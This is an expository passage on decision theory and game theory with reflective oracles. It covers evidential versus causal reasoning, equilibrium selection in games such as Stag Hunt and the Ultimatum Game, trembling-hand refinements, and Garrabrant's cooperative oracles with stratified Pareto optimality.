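Harper also considers a traveller for whom staying in Damascus is worth an extra 5, because they could visit their mother. The fair coin remains the right strategy, with an expected utility of −47.5. If Death is a best responder with the opposite payoffs, a reflective oracle gives the traveller the same 50/50 odds, and the extra 5 changes Death's odds instead, as in the lopsided game of Matching Pennies. Death must look in Damascus 52.5% of the time to leave the traveller indifferent between staying and leaving.

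Fallenstein and colleagues compare their reflection conditions with a similar requirement, self-ratification, which they take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. When two players who predict each other accurately play Matching Pennies, a first player that chooses heads has evidence that the second has foreseen this and will choose tails. The first player would then rather have chosen tails, so choosing heads is not self-ratifying, but flipping a coin is. For the same reason, no reflective oracle can make the first player always choose heads.

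Ratifiability only partly resembles the reflection conditions, because an agent applies it to its own options, while the reflection conditions apply to all of the oracle's answers at once. An agent with a reflective oracle makes one query and never considers what its choice reveals. The requirement that every answer be true eliminates the unstable choices.

Harper's account also explains how an agent can arrive at the right odds, which the oracle's definition does not. It uses Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation. A traveller who leans towards staying, with a probability of, say, 0.6, also thinks Death is more likely to be in Damascus. That makes Aleppo look better, so the traveller starts to lean towards leaving, and the probability of staying settles at one half. Harper argues that a traveller forced to choose at this point would act as a chance device, without needing a coin. The randomness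 would come from the traveller's deliberation, whereas the 2015 agents get theirs from the oracle.

The two copies still defect if their choices must be ratifiable. Suppose one of them learns that it is going to cooperate and concludes that the other will too. With the other's cooperation held fixed, it would get 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating, so cooperation is not ratifiable. If it learns that it is going to defect, it expects the other to defect, and switching would lower its payoff from 1/3 to 0, so defection is ratifiable. The agent uses its choice as evidence when it forms its beliefs about the other copy, but holds those beliefs fixed when it compares its options.

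### Conditioning on one's own action

An evidential reasoner uses the evidence at both stages. To evaluate an action, it assumes it takes that action and calculates its expected payoff from what the others would then probably do. In May 2015 six people, including Jessica Taylor, met at Stanford to look for other equilibrium concepts that reflective oracles might produce, and defined one based on this rule.

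Their evidential equilibrium begins with a probability distribution over combinations of actions, in which the players' actions may be correlated. Each action a player takes should have the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. This conditional payoff is undefined for an action with probability zero, so the group considered distributions that meet the requirement up to a small error, ε, and took the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

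Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. Suppose the players both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise both defect. A player that cooperates can be sure that the other does too and expects a payoff of 2/3, while one that defects can be sure that the other also defects and expects 1/3. Cooperation is better however small ε is, and in the limit as ε goes to 0, both players always cooperate.

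The group also concluded that every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently, so one player's action is no evidence about another's, and the causal and evidential calculations give the same result.

A commenter objected that the definition seemed equivalent to something much simpler, because the tiny probabilities can go on any combinations of actions. To support an outcome, we need only find, for each action a player does not take, some combination in which taking it would leave that player no better off. We then give that combination a tiny probability, so that switching to the action becomes evidence for the combination.

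Evidential equilibrium is such a weak condition that all four cells of the Matching Pennies table satisfy it, although none is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players always choose heads, so the second player always loses, and put the tiny probability on both choosing tails. If the second player switches to tails, this is evidence that the first has switched too, so the second expects to lose either way. Heads is therefore as good as tails for the second player, and the outcome is an evidential equilibrium. The same construction works for the other three cells.

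The group's notes describe the definition as probably wrong and propose another. The new definition covers distributions that give every combination of actions a positive probability and in which every player maximises its evidential expected utility, as well as limits of such distributions. Mutual cooperation still qualifies. Suppose the three other outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma have roughly equal, tiny probabilities. A player that defects then meets a cooperator about half the time, so its expected utility is about (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 2/3, the same as that of a player that cooperates. Small adjustments to the probabilities make the two exactly equal.

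The writer soon decided that this version also seemed wrong, because it fails even for one agent choosing between $20 and $15. Both actions must have positive probability, so both must be best, but $20 is always better than $15. The writer suggested adding small random errors to the players' actions, but did not work this out. The group had also hoped to obtain other equilibria by asking the oracle about different counterfactuals, but ran out of time before constructing them.

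The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already studied a similar concept. In *Dependency Equilibria*, he also lets players' actions depend on one another and argues that the resulting behaviour can be fully rational even in a game played once. In an earlier paper, he defends cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma "without assuming causal mystery", using a decision theory in which agents represent their own future decisions as part of the situation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates Spohn's equilibrium, also taking limits for actions of probability zero, and the restated version likewise allows all four cells of Matching Pennies.

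### Agents that predict their own actions

An evidential agent needs a reason to believe that its choice indicates what others will do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, that reason comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. Each possible universe includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the universes in which it takes that action. If other agents tend to act the same way in those universes, the agent changes its prediction of their behaviour.

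The paper works through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents. Both use the same deterministic program, but neither knows this at the start. Each assigns some probability to the other being an exact copy, and the rest to the other being a stranger whose program was drawn independently from a large pool. They care only about the current round. Cooperating instead of defecting gains an agent 1/3 on the payoff scale used earlier if the other is a copy, and loses it 1/3 if the other is a stranger. Each agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

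Suppose each agent initially assigns a 30% probability to the other being a copy of itself. Both defect in the first round. This is evidence that the other is a copy, because copies would be expected to act identically and a stranger might not. If half the programs in the pool, weighted by probability, also defect in the first round, the probability of a copy rises to 46%, and both defect again. If 40% of the pool defects in both rounds, the probability reaches 52%, which is high enough that both cooperate from the third round on.

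The agents may never reach that point. If half the pool would keep defecting for as long as the other player does, the probability of a copy never rises above 46%, and both agents defect forever. The initial probability therefore determines the outcome, and the paper uses Occam's razor to argue for a high one. A universe with two copies of one program takes about half as much code to describe as a universe with two different programs of similar length, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives more probability to copies.

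The paper proves that any prior of this kind, known as a Solomonoff prior, treats an agent's behaviour and its environment as related. This holds for any programming language used to measure length, and the relation can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs, but the theorem does not guarantee that the probability of a copy is ever high enough for cooperation in a particular game.

In general, such agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, where the agent evaluates its actions by conditioning on them, and those beliefs match what happens. The paper proves this convergence for infinitely repeated games where everyone sees all past actions, provided that the agents' priors give some weight to the true universe and rule out no possible history.

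Beliefs about actions that nobody takes are still unconstrained, as they were under the 2015 paper's condition on W_A. To determine them, the paper defines a second concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which all players share a distribution over the universes that could have been real. This distribution might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to make the players copies. A player uses it only to evaluate actions that it would otherwise never take. Learners that all start with the same beliefs end up close to an embedded equilibrium.

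Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces. Nash equilibria are a special case of embedded equilibria, in which the shared distribution treats the players as unrelated. If it treats them as copies, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Someone has to supply the shared distribution, which, like W_A in the 2015 paper, determines what the players expect after a deviation.

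In another of the paper's examples, agents consider hypotheses only about their environment, not about themselves. One of these hypotheses is that the environment copies the agent's action. If the agents give it enough weight at the start, they also learn to cooperate. They falsely believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, while the self-predicting agents treat their own cooperation only as evidence that the other player will. The false belief is the same as the model W_A(a) = F(a, a), in which both copies' outputs change together.

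### The case for causal reasoning

Harper argues for causal reasoning by using a game in which one action is better whatever the opponent does. Each cell lists your payoff, then your opponent's.

| | Opponent plays B1 | Opponent plays B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A1** | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **You play A2** | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Suppose you are certain that your opponent will make a best response to your choice. If you play A1, you expect B1 and a payoff of 3. If you play A2, you expect B2 and a payoff of 2. An evidential reasoner therefore chooses A1. But A2 gives a higher payoff whichever action the opponent takes, with 10 instead of 3 against B1 and 2 instead of 0 against B2. Harper concludes that evidential reasoning gives the wrong answer. The rules of a normal-form game make the opponent's action independent of yours, even if you are certain how the two are correlated.

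The argument is especially strong for agents with a reflective oracle. If an agent knows the probability that its copy will cooperate, its own action gives it no more evidence about what the copy will do, because the two calls to the oracle are independent. An evidential agent that knew this probability would assign the same expected payoff as a causal agent to every action it sometimes takes. It could justify cooperating only if it were unsure of that probability or relied on beliefs about an action that has probability zero.

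### The case for evidential reasoning

Defenders of evidential decision theory reply first that agents who follow it do better. If Harper's opponent can predict your choice, people who play A1 get 3 and those who play A2 get 2. Similarly, two copies that treat their choices as evidence can get 2/3 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while two causal copies get 1/3 each. A causal agent that considers defecting against a cooperating copy is evaluating an outcome that two copies with definite answers cannot reach.

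*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also argues that replacing an agent's output treats its choice as an intervention from outside the world, which is appropriate if the agent is separate from the system it models. An agent inside the world can't intervene from outside, because the world's laws govern its deliberation too. Replacing its output would therefore make it discard accurate evidence about agents that reason as it does. This argument is awkward for the 2015 paper, which itself criticized classical game theory for treating players as separate from the rest of the world.

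A causal theorist can answer that the evidential copies do well because each is lucky to face the opponent it does. Whatever the copy does, the agent would get 1/3 more by defecting. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether an agent may hold the copy's action fixed while it decides. Theorem 4.1 can't settle this, because its definition of W_i already holds that action fixed.

Evidential and causal reasoners disagree much less about opponents that aren't copies. Harper points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects its opponent to make a best response must expect defection whatever it does. Both kinds of reasoner then defect. An evidential agent that knew it was playing against one of the 2015 paper's agents would also defect, since none of its actions would be evidence that its opponent would cooperate.

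## Which equilibrium gets played

Theorem 4.1 guarantees that best responders with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, however, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents play. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. Agents with the same code and payoffs can behave quite differently under different reflective oracles.

The problem arises even with a single machine. The machine T, which decided whether a court would sit in the earlier example, returns whatever the oracle answers about T. T therefore makes any definite answer true, unlike the liar machine, which makes any definite answer false. The oracle can consistently answer 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. T's code is the same in all three cases, so nobody could work out what T returns by studying it.

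### Stag Hunt

Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let action 1 be Stag, and divide the payoffs by 4 to bring them between 0 and 1. If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability q, Stag is worth q and Hare is worth 3/4. The comparison machine then returns 1 with probability

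(q − 3/4 + 1) / 2 = (1 + 4q) / 8

This equals one half when q is 3/4. A hunter can therefore randomise only if the other hunts stag exactly three quarters of the time, which means that the other is randomising too. If neither randomises, they must make the same choice. That leaves three equilibria:

| Each hunter's probability of Stag | Comparison machine returns 1 with probability | Oracle's answer | Average payoff |
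|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 with probability 3/4 | 3 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1 | 4 |

For each row, there is a reflective oracle that leads the hunters to play that equilibrium. Both hunters would prefer the last row, but if the oracle makes them hunt hare, each is right to do so, because a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The mixed equilibrium gives each hunter no more on average than Hare, and each gets nothing 3/16 of the time.

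A more cooperative decision rule does not necessarily help. The post *reflective oracles and superationality* considers agents that use the oracle to estimate both players' action probabilities, then shift their own slightly if some small change would benefit both. These agents can also get stuck at Hare, because small steps away from it make both hunters worse off. If both hunt stag with probability p, each expects a payoff of 4p² + 3(1 − p), which falls from 3 as p rises from 0 to 3/8 and returns to 3 only when p reaches 3/4.

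The post also describes an agent that keeps raising its probability of Stag despite the loss. Two copies of it end up hunting stag together. But if the agent will raise that probability as far as 3/4 on its own, it averages only 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 against an opponent that always hunts hare, when it could have had 3.

### Leaving the choice to the oracle

A reader of Fallenstein's 2014 essay on truth predicates asked whether different solutions to its reflection conditions amounted to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether this meant outsourcing bargaining problems to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that the framework outsources the choice of equilibrium to the oracle, but hesitated to call a solution a method of selection. Two methods may pick the same equilibrium in a game, in which case the oracle would give the same answers about that game under both. Many different oracles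 also produce the same equilibrium, because each oracle contains information about much more than that game.

An oracle does not have to follow any rule for choosing between equilibria. The existence theorem lets us fix its answers for several Stag Hunts at once. One reflective oracle could make the players hunt stag when a hare is worth 3, hare when it is worth 2, and stag when it is worth 1.

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining problem in which one player proposes a way to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In a simple version with $10, the proposer offers either $5 or $1, and the responder decides in advance whether to accept any offer or only $5.

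| | Responder accepts any offer | Responder accepts only $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers $5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Proposer offers $1** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts it. In others, the proposer offers $5 because the responder might refuse $1. The responder then gets $5 whether or not it would have accepted $1, so its two actions tie and the oracle may randomise between them. The proposer offers $5 as long as the responder insists on it with probability at least 4/9. Whether the responder gets $5 or $1 therefore depends on how the oracle answers a query about a tie.

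### Same payoffs, different programs

Fallenstein and colleagues specify an oracle by its answer probability for each pair (M, p), where M is a particular program. The oracle may therefore have different answer probabilities for two different programs that behave identically, wherever the reflection conditions don't fix those probabilities.

Suppose we copy the Stag Hunt's world program and add an instruction that never runs. The payoffs stay the same, but the hunters make different queries because the comparison machines include the world program's code. We can build a reflective oracle that answers 1 to the queries from the original game and 0 to those from the copy. With this oracle, the players will hunt stag in the original game and hare in the copy, so we can't predict which equilibrium they will play from the payoffs alone.

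In classical game theory, *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) retells a story from von Neumann and Morgenstern in which players consult game theorists, who all give the same advice. Hillas and Kohlberg would let this advice depend on real-life features of the situation that models usually leave out. A reflective oracle plays much the same role as these theorists, and the text of the programs is one such feature.

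The text can also restrict which equilibria are possible. If two players in a symmetric game run exactly the same program, they make the same query and must have the same probability of choosing each action. This excludes none of the three equilibria in Stag Hunt, because both hunters play the same strategy in each. But in a game that rewards players for choosing different actions, it excludes the equilibria in which their strategies differ.

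For example, two radio stations each choose one of two frequencies. If they choose differently, both get 1. If they choose the same frequency, they interfere and both get 0. In the two best equilibria, the stations choose different frequencies with certainty, so both always get 1.

Two copies of one program cannot play either of these equilibria. If the program returns 1 with probability x, action 1 is worth 1 − x and action 0 is worth x. The comparison machine returns 1 with probability

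((1 − x) − x + 1) / 2 = 1 − x

The liar machine returns 1 with the same probability, so x must be one half here too. The stations choose different frequencies only half the time, and each earns 1/2 on average.

If one station's program had an extra instruction that never runs, the two queries would be different. The oracle could then answer 0 to one and 1 to the other, and both stations would earn 1. The extra instruction doesn't guarantee this outcome, because other reflective oracles would still answer each query 0 or 1 with equal probability.

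### Small changes and sudden jumps

The set of reflective oracles is not convex, so a blend of two reflective oracles may not be reflective. Suppose T always returns 0 under one oracle and always returns 1 under another. A blend that answers like the second oracle 70% of the time would make T return 1 with probability 0.7. To be reflective, the blend would then have to answer 1 every time, which it doesn't.

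The same thing happens in Stag Hunt. An equal blend of the oracle that makes both players hunt hare and the one that makes both hunt stag would make each player hunt stag with probability 1/2. Each comparison machine would then return 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle should make both hunt hare instead. Sets of Nash equilibria can be non-convex for the same reason.

The proof that reflective oracles exist still holds despite these gaps. Kakutani's theorem requires the set of truthful answers to be convex for each fixed way the machines might behave. This holds because the truthful probabilities for a query are 0 alone, 1 alone, or everything from 0 to 1. The gaps appear only among the fixed points, which are the oracles whose answers are truthful about the behaviour they produce.

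Because of these gaps, a small change in a game can force a large change in the oracle's answers. Suppose a hare is worth h instead of 3. If h is below 0, so that hunting hare is a net loss, both players hunt stag under every reflective oracle. If h is above 4, both hunt hare. If h is between 0 and 4, the game has three equilibria, in which each player hunts stag with probability 0, h/4 or 1.

As h rises from −1 to 5, the probability of Stag must therefore fall from 1 to 0. It cannot fall gradually, because the only equilibrium probability between 0 and 1 is h/4, which rises with h. So for any reflective oracle, there must be two values of h, as close together as we like, at which a hunter's probability of Stag differs by at least one half. One oracle might make the players switch to Hare when h passes 1, and another when it passes 3.9.

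Allowing approximate equilibria does not remove the jump, since with a small enough tolerance they stay close to the exact ones. The jump makes it hard to analyse what kind of agent would do best, because a slight change to an agent's program can abruptly change how everyone behaves. Oracles whose answers are correlated do form a convex set.

### Adding noise to the oracle's answers

Some equilibria exist only because of a tie. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose action 1, and 0 otherwise.

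| | Second plays 0 | Second plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays 0** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player chooses action 1 with probability q, the first player's comparison machine returns 1 with probability (1 + q) / 2. If q is positive, this probability is above one half, so the oracle must answer 1. But if q is zero, the two actions tie and the oracle may answer 0. Both players can therefore always choose action 0 and get nothing, although neither would lose anything by trying action 1.

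In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a way to rule out such equilibria. He supposed that each player's hand trembles, so that every action has a small chance of happening by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of games with mistakes, as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero. Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, describes the perfect equilibria as a subset of the Nash equilibria.

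Reflective oracles have a natural version of this. Suppose each call to the oracle has a small probability, ε, of returning a fair coin flip instead of the oracle's answer. For each ε, some oracle is truthful about programs whose oracle calls have this noise. A trembling-hand reflective oracle is a limit of such oracles as ε goes to zero.

If ε is 0.02, each player in the game above chooses action 1 at least 1% of the time. Each comparison machine then returns 1 with probability at least 0.505, so the oracle must answer 1 to both players. The same argument works for any positive ε. In the limit as ε goes to 0, both players always choose action 1, which rules out the worthless equilibrium.

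In Stag Hunt, both pure equilibria and the mixed one survive the noise. When the oracle answers 0 to both hunters, the noise makes each of them hunt stag 1% of the time, which raises the probability that a comparison machine returns 1 from 0.125 to only 0.13. When the oracle answers 1 to both, the noise lowers that probability from 0.625 to 0.62. The pure equilibria survive because neither change moves the probability across one half.

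*Lecture 04* (Dán 2025), from a course on computational game theory, states that an equilibrium of a finite two-player game is trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better. In the worthless equilibrium, action 1 weakly dominates action 0. Neither Stag nor Hare is weakly dominated, since each is the better choice when the opponent also plays it.

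The test has a less welcome result in the Ultimatum Game, where it rules out the even split and leaves the responder with $1. A responder who accepts any offer never does worse than one who insists on $5, and does better if noise makes the proposer offer $1 by mistake.

Noise does not even reliably remove worthless equilibria. An example from Myerson, which Dán uses as an exercise, adds a third action to the game above, a disastrous one that nobody would deliberately take. When either player takes it, both get −9 if the other chooses action 1 and −7 otherwise. Suppose both players normally choose action 0 but make each of the two possible mistakes 1% of the time. Action 1 then has an expected payoff of 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and action 0 has −0.07. The risk of the third action therefore makes action 0 the better choice, and the worthless equilibrium survives.

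When agents compare their actions in turn, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. If they first compare actions 0 and 1, then compare the winner with the disaster, a single wrong answer can make them choose either action 1 or the disaster. These two mistakes are about equally likely, so the worthless equilibrium survives. If the agents leave action 0 until last, they choose the disaster only after two wrong answers in a row. With the same noise, they choose action 1 by mistake about 1% of the time and the disaster only 0.01% of the time. Action 1 is then better than action 0, so the worthless equilibrium disappears.

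### How players know which equilibrium they are in

Nash argued that rational players should play an equilibrium. In a passage quoted in van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Nash assumes that a rational prediction is unique, that players can use it, and that knowing it gives them no reason to act against it. Van Damme points out that this argument seems to require a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed such a theory in 1988, but van Damme concludes that the requirements for a good solution can easily conflict.

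Hillas and Kohlberg suppose there is an established way to play the game, then ask whether anyone who knows it has a reason to do something else. They think it is unclear which equilibrium rational players would choose in their own version of Stag Hunt. If players generally prefer to be safe, they will probably hunt hare, and if they generally coordinate on efficient outcomes, they will probably hunt stag. Hillas and Kohlberg add a third player who in effect bets on which of the two will happen, and this player cannot work out how to bet just from knowing that the hunters are rational.

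*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* is a post about how agents that commit to policies in advance could coordinate. A comment under it objects that the definition of equilibrium assumes players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, which is doubtful when there are several. A single decision-maker who is unsure about its surroundings still has a best action given its beliefs. In equilibrium theory, a player's rational action depends instead on what the other player actually does, and the theory doesn't explain how the player would find that out.

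Suppose hunter A thinks B is 80% likely to hunt stag, and B thinks A is 60% likely to. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same, so A hunts stag and B hunts hare. Each has chosen correctly given its beliefs, but A catches nothing.

A reflective oracle answers the objection about knowledge. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about each other. A hunter can query the oracle to measure, to any precision, the probability that the other hunter's program will hunt stag. Hillas and Kohlberg's third player would need only its usual single query to bet correctly. A player also can't be unsure which oracle it has, because every world it considers possible contains the same one.

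But the oracle only shifts the problem of selecting that equilibrium from the players to whoever specifies the world. In Fallenstein's 2014 essay, the oracles are devices that one could build in an imaginary world where the laws of physics depend on how the oracles answer. Whether hunters in that world go after stag or hare would be a fact of physics, which their payoffs and reasoning could not explain.

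The post suggests that selecting an equilibrium requires learning. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they repeat the game, either in reality or in their imagination, and the post describes the alternatives as artificial. An oracle that is right before anyone has played seems artificial in the same way. But repetition creates its own selection problem, because according to the Folk Theorem, repeated games have a very large number of equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone.

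If someone has to choose the oracle anyway, they could choose one under which the hunters catch the stag. A cooperative oracle is chosen this way for every game at once.

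## Choosing the oracle so that outcomes are Pareto optimal

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off. In Stag Hunt, the outcome where both hunters hunt hare is not Pareto optimal, because both would get more if they both hunted stag. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle chosen so that, when several sets of answers would be truthful, it gives a set that is Pareto optimal for the players involved. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) introduced the idea, which came from Garrabrant's joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

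Garrabrant stopped the series of posts before it reached a formal definition. A researcher who writes as Diffractor continued it in September 2018 with a definition and two theorems, but only sketched one proof and left out the rest.

### Two players who match each other

In Garrabrant's main example, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with the same probability as the other. A player can do this by using the oracle to measure the opponent's probability of cooperating and comparing it with a random number drawn digit by digit, as described earlier.

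With the payoffs used earlier, a player that cooperates with probability p against an opponent that cooperates with probability q expects

(1 + 2q − p) / 3

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3. When two matching players meet, their probabilities of cooperating, p and q, only have to be equal. An oracle could therefore truthfully report that both always defect, that both cooperate 40% of the time, or that both always cooperate. Each player's expected payoff is (1 + p) / 3, which is highest when p is 1, so a cooperative oracle should make them always cooperate.

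### Why ordinary Pareto optimality fails

A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, including programs that have preferences about other programs' games. Garrabrant points out that for every program with a utility function, there is another program with the opposite utility function. Any change that makes one better off makes the other worse off, so every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense.

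Suppose we add a jailer who takes no action and whose utility is 1 minus the average of the two matching players' payoffs. If the players always cooperate, they get 2/3 each and the jailer gets 1/3. If they always defect, they get 1/3 each and the jailer gets 2/3. Any increase in cooperation hurts the jailer, so every value of p is Pareto optimal for the three of them.

The solution is to ignore the jailer, because the prisoners' programs never refer to it. Each player consists of two programs, one that chooses its action and one that calculates its utility. A player depends on another if either of its programs may query the oracle about that other player. If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A also depends on C. Every player depends on itself. The prisoners depend on each other and the jailer depends on both prisoners, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

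*Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, uses this relation to define a new kind of improvement. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for player P if:

- P is better off;
- no player that P depends on is worse off;
- every player that does not depend on P acts as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for P if no available change is an improvement of this kind. The 2018 version applies the definition to reflective oracles and replaces the last condition with one requiring that players who do not depend on P get the same utility as before. This condition is needed because every game uses the same oracle. Without it, a change that helped two hunters could count as an improvement even if it hurt the players of an unrelated game.

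If the prisoners switch from always defecting to always cooperating, this is a stratified improvement for each of them. The jailer is worse off, but that doesn't count against the improvement because the prisoners do not depend on the jailer. The reverse change helps the jailer but is not a stratified improvement for it, because the jailer depends on the prisoners and they would be worse off. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum.

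### Objections to the definition

A commenter on the 2018 version argued that its definition could not work. To rule out outcomes that are Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense, the definition has to count some changes that hurt someone as improvements. But it requires some players to be no worse off and others to be exactly as well off as before. The commenter concluded that nobody could lose, so every stratified improvement was also an ordinary Pareto improvement. The author replied that the definition allowed some changes that the ordinary one rejects, but gave no example.

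The author was right, and the jailer is an example. The commenter assumed that the conditions together covered every player, but they leave out the spectators the definition is meant to ignore, who depend on P without P depending on them. The write-up made this harder to see because it introduced its symbol for dependence in one direction and then used it in the other.

A more serious objection arises if the jailer must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to one prisoner and can choose which. The prisoners' utilities now depend on the jailer's action, so all three players depend on one another. If the jailer's preferences are still exactly opposed to the prisoners', every level of matching cooperation is stratified Pareto optimal again. The commenter who raised this case thought the prisoners should still ignore the jailer, and called the notion of dependence "too binary". Garrabrant agreed but had no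 better notion to offer.

A program can also create a dependence without changing anyone's payoffs. If one prisoner's program made a pointless query about the jailer, the jailer would count as a participant and could block every improvement. Stratified Pareto optimality therefore depends on how programs are written as well as on what they do.

### When a cooperative oracle exists

With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum exists if each player's rule for responding to the others meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. To prove this, we start with a group of players who depend only on one another, such as the prisoners, and choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal for that group. We then fix their behaviour and repeat the process with the remaining players until none are left.

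This method can fail with infinitely many players, because there may be no first group. Suppose there is one player for every integer, and each wants to return 1 as often as possible. A player must return 1 half as often as the player before it, unless that player never returns 1, in which case it may choose any probability. Unless every player's probability is zero, some player must be the first with a nonzero probability. But however early that player comes, an earlier one could have started instead, with a probability of 1, which would be a stratified improvement for the earlier player.

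The definition therefore has to allow limits. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player come arbitrarily close to it. In the infinite chain, the outcome in which nobody returns 1 qualifies, because any particular player's probability of returning 1 shrinks towards zero as the start of the chain moves further back.

The main theorem of the 2018 write-up is that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player. The same oracle is fully stratified Pareto optimal for players in finite groups whose chains of dependence end. This second result covers nearly all the games game theorists study, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with a jailer.

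A second theorem links the players' strategies to oracles. It considers combinations of strategies in which each player responds to the others as its program prescribes. For each such combination, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players play it, provided that:

- there are finitely many players, each with finitely many actions;
- the players query the oracle only about one another;
- their programs halt with probability 1;
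- each player's strategy varies continuously with the others' probabilities.

If the combination is also Pareto optimal among those available, there is a cooperative oracle that produces it.

The matching players meet the continuity condition, but best responders do not, because they switch abruptly between actions at a tie. The condition is hard to drop because, although the oracle can answer freely at ties, its answers may not produce every mixture of the possible responses.

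For example, suppose a player has three moves and its opponent flips a fair coin. The player asks the oracle twice whether the opponent returns 1 with probability greater than one half. It plays move 1 if both answers are 1, move 2 if only the first is, and move 3 if the first is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the moves have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. When x is 1/2 these are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and when x is 1 the player always plays move 1. An equal blend of these two strategies would play move 3 with probability 1/4, which requires x to be 3/4. But the blend would play move 1 with probability 5/8, and x² is only 9/16 when x is 3/4. No oracle produces the blend, so the set of possible responses lacks the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires.

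For best responders, the construction by Fallenstein and colleagues fills the gap, since it already provides a reflective oracle for every Nash equilibrium.

### What the oracle can and cannot change

Garrabrant limits a cooperative oracle to choosing between fixed points. Programs still follow their source code, and the oracle still has to answer truthfully, so a cooperative oracle helps only when more than one set of answers would be true.

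In Stag Hunt, best responders reach the good equilibrium, where both hunt stag, if the oracle is stratified Pareto optimal for them. Suppose a reflective oracle makes both hunters hunt hare. We can keep its answers about every program that does not depend on the hunters, change the answers to the hunters' two queries to 1, and use the existence theorem to find truthful answers to everything else. The new oracle is reflective, both hunters gain, and players who do not depend on them are unaffected. The original oracle was therefore not stratified Pareto optimal for the hunters.

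In the Prisoner's Dilemma, best responders still defect, because only one answer to each query is true. The table shows the outcomes when best responders play the earlier games.

| Game | Payoffs under different reflective oracles | Payoffs under a cooperative oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 3, 3 or 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Radio stations running the same program | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
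| Radio stations running different programs | 1/2, 1/2 or 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ultimatum Game with $10 | 5, 5 or 9, 1 | 5, 5 or 9, 1 |

In the last row, the proposer prefers 9, 1 and the responder prefers 5, 5, so both outcomes are Pareto optimal and a cooperative oracle may produce either. It removes outcomes that are bad for everyone but does not settle conflicts over how to divide the gains.

### Players with a standard of fairness

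To cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players need a rule other than best response. Matching works well between copies if the oracle is cooperative, but less well against other opponents. A best responder defects, so the matching player does too. If an opponent always tries to cooperate with a probability 0.01 lower than the matching player's, the only consistent outcome is that both defect. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the matching player cooperates as well, although it could safely defect and gain 1/3.

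*Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining*, another post in the series, describes a more general approach. Each player specifies which outcomes are acceptable to it, meaning those in which it does not consider itself exploited. Each player must have an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and these responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. At least one outcome is then acceptable to everyone, and the procedure picks a Pareto optimal one from all such outcomes.

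For example, a player might refuse to cooperate more often than its opponent but be willing to cooperate less often. Two such players must cooperate equally often, and the procedure picks full cooperation. But if one of them meets an opponent that always cooperates, it is willing to cooperate with any probability. All of these outcomes are Pareto optimal, since more cooperation helps the opponent and hurts the player, so an arbitrary choice among them determines whether the player exploits the opponent.

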